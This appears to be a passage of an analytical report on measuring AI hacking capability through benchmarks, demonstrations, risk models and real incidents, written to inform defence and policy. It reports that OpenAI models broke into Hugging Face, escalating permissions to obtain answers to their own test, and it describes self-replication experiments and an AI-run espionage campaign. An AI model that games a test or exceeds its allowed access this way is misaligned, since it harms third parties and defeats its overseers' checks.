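The UK's NCSC took the same approach after Zero Energy, but its advice was more detailed and more urgent. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", disconnect services that don't need the internet, and take old systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He gave this advice without treating the result as proof that AI could beat well-defended organisations, and he acknowledged that none of it was new.

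The advice to organisations was also to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security. Haigh expected open-weight models to match Astra during 2027, because they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Astra was released in September 2026, so a lag of that length would mean they match it between January and March. An organisation that takes a year to replace an old system would already be too late to finish by then.

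The advice is consistent with the caveats, because a company has reason to patch its servers even without proof that AI can beat a good security team.

### On trend, or urgent?

US policymakers received two interpretations of the spring's evidence. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June that the new models continued a long-standing trend rather than marking a sudden jump. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called Mythos Preview another leap and asked for urgent action.

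Meserole's main numerical evidence was researchers' forecast in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%. Mythos Preview scored 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the projection.

Six percentage points look small partly because the score can't go above 100%. On the S-shaped curve that capability indexes use, the predicted rise from 60% to 87% is about 1.5 units of ability. The rise from 80% to 93% is about 1.2 units and took only a few months. The 1.2 figure is rough because scores this close to 100% are unreliable. Even so, the forecast is poor evidence against a jump, also because it concerned software repair and the disputed jump was in writing exploits.

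The testimony's other evidence was a series of discoveries by AI systems: the SQLite bug from DARPA's contest in 2024, 15 zero-days found by the CyberGym team in spring 2025, and about 20 found by Google's Big Sleep that summer. IAPS adds more than 500 found by Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and thousands found by Mythos Preview in April. The count rose at least 25-fold in the about six months between Big Sleep's discoveries and Opus 4.6's, and then rose by another large factor by April. The trend is rising, but developers also searched much harder in 2026, so the counts don't show whether the models improved faster than before.

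Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. This is better evidence because it compares models on hacking tests. It favours IAPS's view that there was a jump, though the lower end of the estimate's range was only three months.

IAPS's numbers also need some caution. It says the UK government estimates that hacking ability doubles every four months, but AISI's figure was 4.7 months. It also cites data in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Recent figures like this can be too low, because flaws that attackers will take a year to exploit aren't in the data yet.

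The two disagree less about policy than their framing suggests. Meserole said the trend was no reason to dismiss the new abilities, and that policymakers who were surprised should treat this as a wake-up call. If hacking ability doubles every few months, progress is alarming even when it stays on trend.

Meserole warned that many public benchmarks were close to saturation and called for tests based on realistic threats. IAPS wanted more money for CAISI to improve testing, partly because most evaluations relied on what developers reported about their own models.

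Meserole and IAPS differed more on what else to set up. Meserole, who said the testimony would not advocate specific policies, favoured improving existing channels between companies and the government over creating new ones. IAPS proposed a federal office for statistics on cyber incidents, public rewards for finding flaws in open-source software, and a version of Project Glasswing for the equipment that runs power grids and water systems. The original project seemed to include none of the major makers of that equipment.

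### The cost of each kind of error

A government that acts on a single successful demonstration may be responding to an unrepresentative result, but if it waits for a benchmark score, it may respond too late. How much evidence it should demand depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a missed danger, acting is worthwhile once the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the chance has to exceed 50%.

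Following the NCSC's advice wastes little effort if the alarm is false, since faster patching also stops human attackers. Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was far more disruptive. Customers, including organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence, lost both models for almost three weeks. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) argued that some of the damage couldn't be undone.

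A short delay to compare Fable 5 with weaker models would probably have avoided most of this. The delay would have been risky only if the jailbreak had given attackers something new. The government could have kept access open for trusted defenders in the meantime.

Waiting for a better benchmark usually takes much longer. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. If a government had responded to Mythos Preview by commissioning a similar test and waited for the results before acting, it could have used up most of the time it had to prepare.

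The score might not have given any warning even then. A rule that required action once a model solved Zero Energy would have had no effect with GPT-5.6 Sol and taken full effect with GPT-6 Astra.

Waiting is riskiest with open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict a closed model after its release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The White House told developers in August that its testing programme would not include open-weight models.

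## Using demonstrations and scores together

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, it had evidence from both striking attacks and high benchmark scores, and its staff had to judge what the two together showed about the model. Other groups have tried to make such judgements more systematic. Some turn demonstrations into benchmark tasks, or repeat one demonstration on many models. Others look at each step of an attack and estimate how much cheaper or more damaging AI makes the whole attack.

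### Benchmark tasks that are also demonstrations

The most direct approach is to make every task in a benchmark a small demonstration. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) presents 15 original tasks, each built around a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. In one task, the agent has to take over another user's open connection and read a file on a remote machine, and in another it has to deface a website. The agent gets a flag if it succeeds, as in a CTF task.

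ATT&CK sorts its techniques into 14 tactics, or aims, such as getting in, avoiding detection and stealing data. 3CB's designers set out to cover all 14, so that policymakers could see which parts of an attack a model can do, with a concrete example of each. They imagined telling officials that a model had completed the same tasks as the hackers behind NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack.

A sentence like that is easy to understand, but it could badly mislead. In 3CB's phishing task, the agent knows that the target opens every link that arrives by email, so it can pass without persuading anyone. Persuasion is the hard part of real phishing. The designers expected their tasks to look simplistic next to real attacks, and they didn't claim that the results would carry over to them.

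The coverage is also thin. ATT&CK listed 637 techniques and sub-techniques at the time, so 15 tasks cover about 2% of them.

The scoring rule is also generous, because it counts a model as capable of a task if any attempt succeeds. The reason is that a well-funded attacker could probably find an even better set-up than the testers did. But the number of attempts ranged from 10 to 228, depending on the model and task. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 228, so some differences between models may only reflect how many attempts each model was given.

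The designers also published completion rates and the runs themselves, which is a strength. GPT-4o solved one of the hardest tasks, but only once in all the trials. Models rarely found a password written in plain text in a long list of old commands, a task the designers had thought very easy. A policymaker who watched only GPT-4o's successful run, without seeing the completion rates, would get the wrong impression.

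The results also depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o's completion rate rose by 25 percentage points when it wrote its commands in a different format, and safety filters hid much of what OpenAI's o1 models could do. The best models of 2024 solved about three-quarters of 3CB's tasks, so it would probably be of little use for measuring today's models.

### Repeating one demonstration on many models

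A demonstration is much more informative if the tester repeats it on older models. Palisade Research did this in 2026 for self-replication, in which an agent breaks into another machine and sets up a working copy of an AI model there. Its tests included three generations of models each from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

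*Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 33% for GPT-5.4. Among models that anyone can download, Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33%, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B reached 6–19%.

The trend depends a lot on which model represents the frontier. If Opus 4.6 had come out a few months later, the best rate that year might have been 33%, and the trend would have looked far less dramatic.

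"Self-replication" is also a slightly misleading name for the top results, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied a Qwen model rather than themselves. The testers chose which kinds of flaw the target machines had, so the 81% isn't a success rate against ordinary companies. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known techniques.

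Repeating a test doesn't remove all the selection bias either. Many of the alarming abilities that Palisade Research looks for will be ones that older models lacked, so it will tend to find steep rises in success rates. Results from later models on the same test won't have this problem, but the best success rate is already 81%, which leaves little room to measure progress.

### Which steps get cheaper, and for whom

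An attack can fail at any step, so an improvement matters most at the steps that hold attackers back. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a four-stage method for measuring this:

1. Collect a representative set of attacks, such as phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the steps that cost attackers the most time, effort or expertise, or that are hardest to repeat on many targets.
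3. Design tests of whether AI makes those steps cheaper.
4. Combine the results into one "cost differential score" for the model.

To see why bottlenecks matter, suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $80,000 goes to finding and exploiting a flaw. Halving that $80,000 would save $40,000, while making every other step free would save $20,000.

The team wrote 50 new tasks and tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 8 of the 10 easiest tasks, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and similar skills, but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities.

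The last stage is the weak point. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to measure costs, but they published success rates and a colour-coded chart of where AI might save attackers money. A 40% success rate could mean a large saving or almost none, depending on whether the task would take a skilled person a week or ten minutes.

A saving also matters more to some attackers than to others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point where a particular actor becomes able to cause a particular harm. The ladder is what the actor can use to get there, including skills, money, equipment and access. A state or a criminal gang already has much of what it needs, and AI supplies some of the rest.

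A model with a given benchmark score can help some attackers much more than others, depending on the skills they already have. Suppose a model writes excellent exploits but fails to keep long attacks on track. It would save some time for a state with its own exploit writers. A criminal gang that is good at everything except writing exploits could use it to start attacking much harder targets. A novice might use it to get into one machine and then not know what to do next.

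CSIS wants testers to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Testers would specify the harm, the actor and the bottleneck, and report which obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives companies similar advice on writing detailed threat scenarios.

This is the right comparison, but it is very hard to make. CSIS offers no measurements for hacking, and testers can't recruit a foreign intelligence service for a trial, so the comparison has to be a guess for the most capable attackers.

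### Turning scores into expected losses

Risk models make those guesses explicit. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that no hacking benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model carrying out ransomware attacks on its own. Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to provide that link in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Murray works at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk.

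They modelled nine scenarios, each with its own type of attacker, target and method. For each one, they estimate

expected yearly loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success.

In one scenario, skilled criminal gangs get into smaller companies through flaws in public-facing applications. They steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate that 10 such gangs make 200 attempts each per year, with a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million per success:

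10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code and 65% for spreading through the network. Many of the numbers are educated guesses. For example, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts per gang, and Murray and colleagues settled on 200.

Next, experts estimate how AI would change the numbers. They assume that attackers have a model that can solve a specific task from Cybench or BountyBench and any easier task. They give a best guess and a range for each number, discuss their reasons with one another, and then revise their estimates. A computer simulation combines the results.

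This method combines the two kinds of evidence. The experts respond to a concrete example of what a model can do, and the benchmark's ranking of tasks by difficulty connects that example to a score.

This approach has several weak points. Models don't solve tasks in a fixed order of difficulty, so the hardest task a model can solve is only a rough summary of its ability. Neither benchmark tests social skills, so Murray and colleagues had to use Cybench even for estimates about ransom negotiations. Nine human experts covered the ransomware scenario, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts for the other eight scenarios.

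The simulated experts also covered the ransomware scenario, with these results:

| AI available to attackers | Most likely yearly loss | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million – $1.7 billion |
| A model that saturates both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million – $2.9 billion |

The $1 million difference between the $102 million and $103 million figures does not measure how much AI added, because the first figure is a simple product and the second is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. The human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

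Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which seems right. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* asks where a threshold for action should lie, for example at a 10% increase in cybercrime. An estimate whose upper end is about 200 times its lower end can't show whether cybercrime has risen by 10%.

The models are more useful for finding exactly where experts disagree. If two experts agree about every step of an attack but disagree about how many gangs will attempt it, another exploit benchmark won't settle that question.

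Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they don't model how defenders would respond. Limits on access and defenders' responses could greatly reduce the losses. The best models have since saturated Cybench, so the estimates tied to it can no longer distinguish between them.

Other researchers use a similar structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes networks of linked probabilities, which Murray and colleagues also use. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the field is based on a small number of publications, so agreement between these models isn't strong evidence that their shared assumptions are right.

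### Checking the estimates against real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent reportedly carried out most of the operation, from scouting targets to stealing data. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* calls it one of the first confirmed cases of its kind and says a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible.

Tests from early that year would have led people to expect much less. In March, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the Gemini model could neither carry out a whole attack nor give significant help with a high-impact one. That conclusion was reasonable for one model limited to 30 commands per attempt, but it poorly predicted what a stronger model with a better harness would do by the end of the year.

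Later scores were more useful as a warning. According to Irregular, the best models solved almost none of its hard private tasks in mid-2025 but about 60% by late autumn. On Cybench, most models scored below 25% in late 2024, and the best model scored 82% in November 2025.

Irregular had also found that models were good at individual tasks but poor at keeping to a strategy in a large, unfamiliar network. The campaign fits this finding well, since people chose the targets, checked the model's output and made the key decisions, and the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist. So the tests of late 2025 were a fairly good guide to the kind of help AI could give, though nobody could have predicted from them when a group would use it.

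Other attacks support CSIS's point that the attacker's own skills matter. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025–2026, one capable person directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to scout hundreds of servers and improve exploits quickly. CSIS cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups will probably gain the most. They know enough to spot model mistakes that novices often miss, and they have more to gain than elite state hackers.

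That spring, CSIS still described autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational". In July, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face exploited an unknown vulnerability, gained wider permissions and moved between systems to get answers to the test they were taking. The incident is very good evidence that models could already do most of an attack on a real company by themselves. It isn't evidence about how attackers use AI, because no criminal was involved.

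AI-assisted attacks then rose in autumn 2026, as one would expect from the rising scores. But this doesn't show that attackers needed the newest abilities, since they may have made more use of what models could already do. CrowdStrike had counted an 89% increase in attacks by groups using AI between 2024 and 2025, and CSIS notes that most of those attacks relied on existing methods.

Counts like these can also rise because people look more closely, even if the number of attacks stays the same. If there are 1,000 AI-assisted attacks a year and investigators recognise 10% of them, they will report 100. If they learn to recognise 20%, they will report 200.

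Incident reports are selective in other ways too. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations and can't report the ones they never noticed. An AI company can monitor its own models but not the ones people run on their own machines. AI also removes some of the clues investigators use, such as bad grammar in emails or a programmer's habits.

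These gaps bias the evidence in both directions. Dramatic successes get more attention than failures, which makes AI look more effective than it is, but careful attackers are less likely to be in the sample, which makes AI look less effective. If no autonomous attacks have been reported, that is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened, while one well-documented case is enough to show that they are possible.

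### Reading the results for one new model

Suppose a company announces a new model with three results. The model exploited 60% of a set of 200 known flaws, a record, while its predecessor exploited 45% with the same harness and budget. The new model also wrote a working attack on a hardened phone. It failed all five runs on a cyber range, a simulated corporate network with no active defenders.

An observer's estimates might change like this (the starting values are invented):

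| Claim about the model | Before | After the score | After the exploit | After the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exploits known flaws more often than its predecessor | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| It can sometimes break into hardened products | 50% | 60% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| It can usually take over a network like the one in the range | 40% | 45% | 50% | 1–30% |

The record score practically settles the first claim. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The observer should still ask for results on flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, in case that data contained some of the answers. An index like the Cyber-ECI could then show whether the gain is ahead of the trend. The score is only weak evidence for the other two claims, because a model can do well on known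 flaws without doing well on hardened phones or long attacks.

The phone exploit settles the second claim if experts confirmed it on the version people use. But it is very weak evidence of how often the model succeeds unless the company also reports how many products it tried.

If "usually" means that a model succeeds on the range in 60% of runs, and the alternative is a model that succeeds in 5%, the probability of five failures in a row is about 1% for the first model and 77% for the second. An observer who initially gives a 50% chance that the model is the first kind would lower that estimate to about 1% after seeing five failures.

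That calculation treats the five runs as independent. If the transcripts show that every run got stuck in the same place for the same reason, five runs give little more evidence than one, and the estimate falls only to about 30%. Even if the chance that the model usually succeeds is only 1%, it could easily still succeed in one run out of 20, which would worry anyone defending a large number of companies.

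The transcripts also show how the model failed. If it failed to exploit an ordinary internal service, which the other results suggest it should be good at, the observer should suspect a fault in the harness or the range. If it kept losing track of passwords it had already found, all three results are consistent with a model that is good at exploits but bad at long attacks. Such a model would help a skilled gang much more than a novice. The best next test would start the model just past the point where it got stuck, to find out whether it can do the rest.

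The observer can also put the results into the ransomware model. The gangs in that scenario use known flaws, so the record score is a reason to raise their chance of getting in, perhaps from 60% to 80%. The phone exploit has little bearing on that chance, and the failed range is a reason to keep the estimates for the later steps unchanged. The expected loss then rises from $102 million to about $137 million a year. If the AI model also attracts five more gangs, the loss rises to about $205 million. The extra gangs add about twice as much to the loss as the record score does, but their number is a guess, and none of the three tests measures it.
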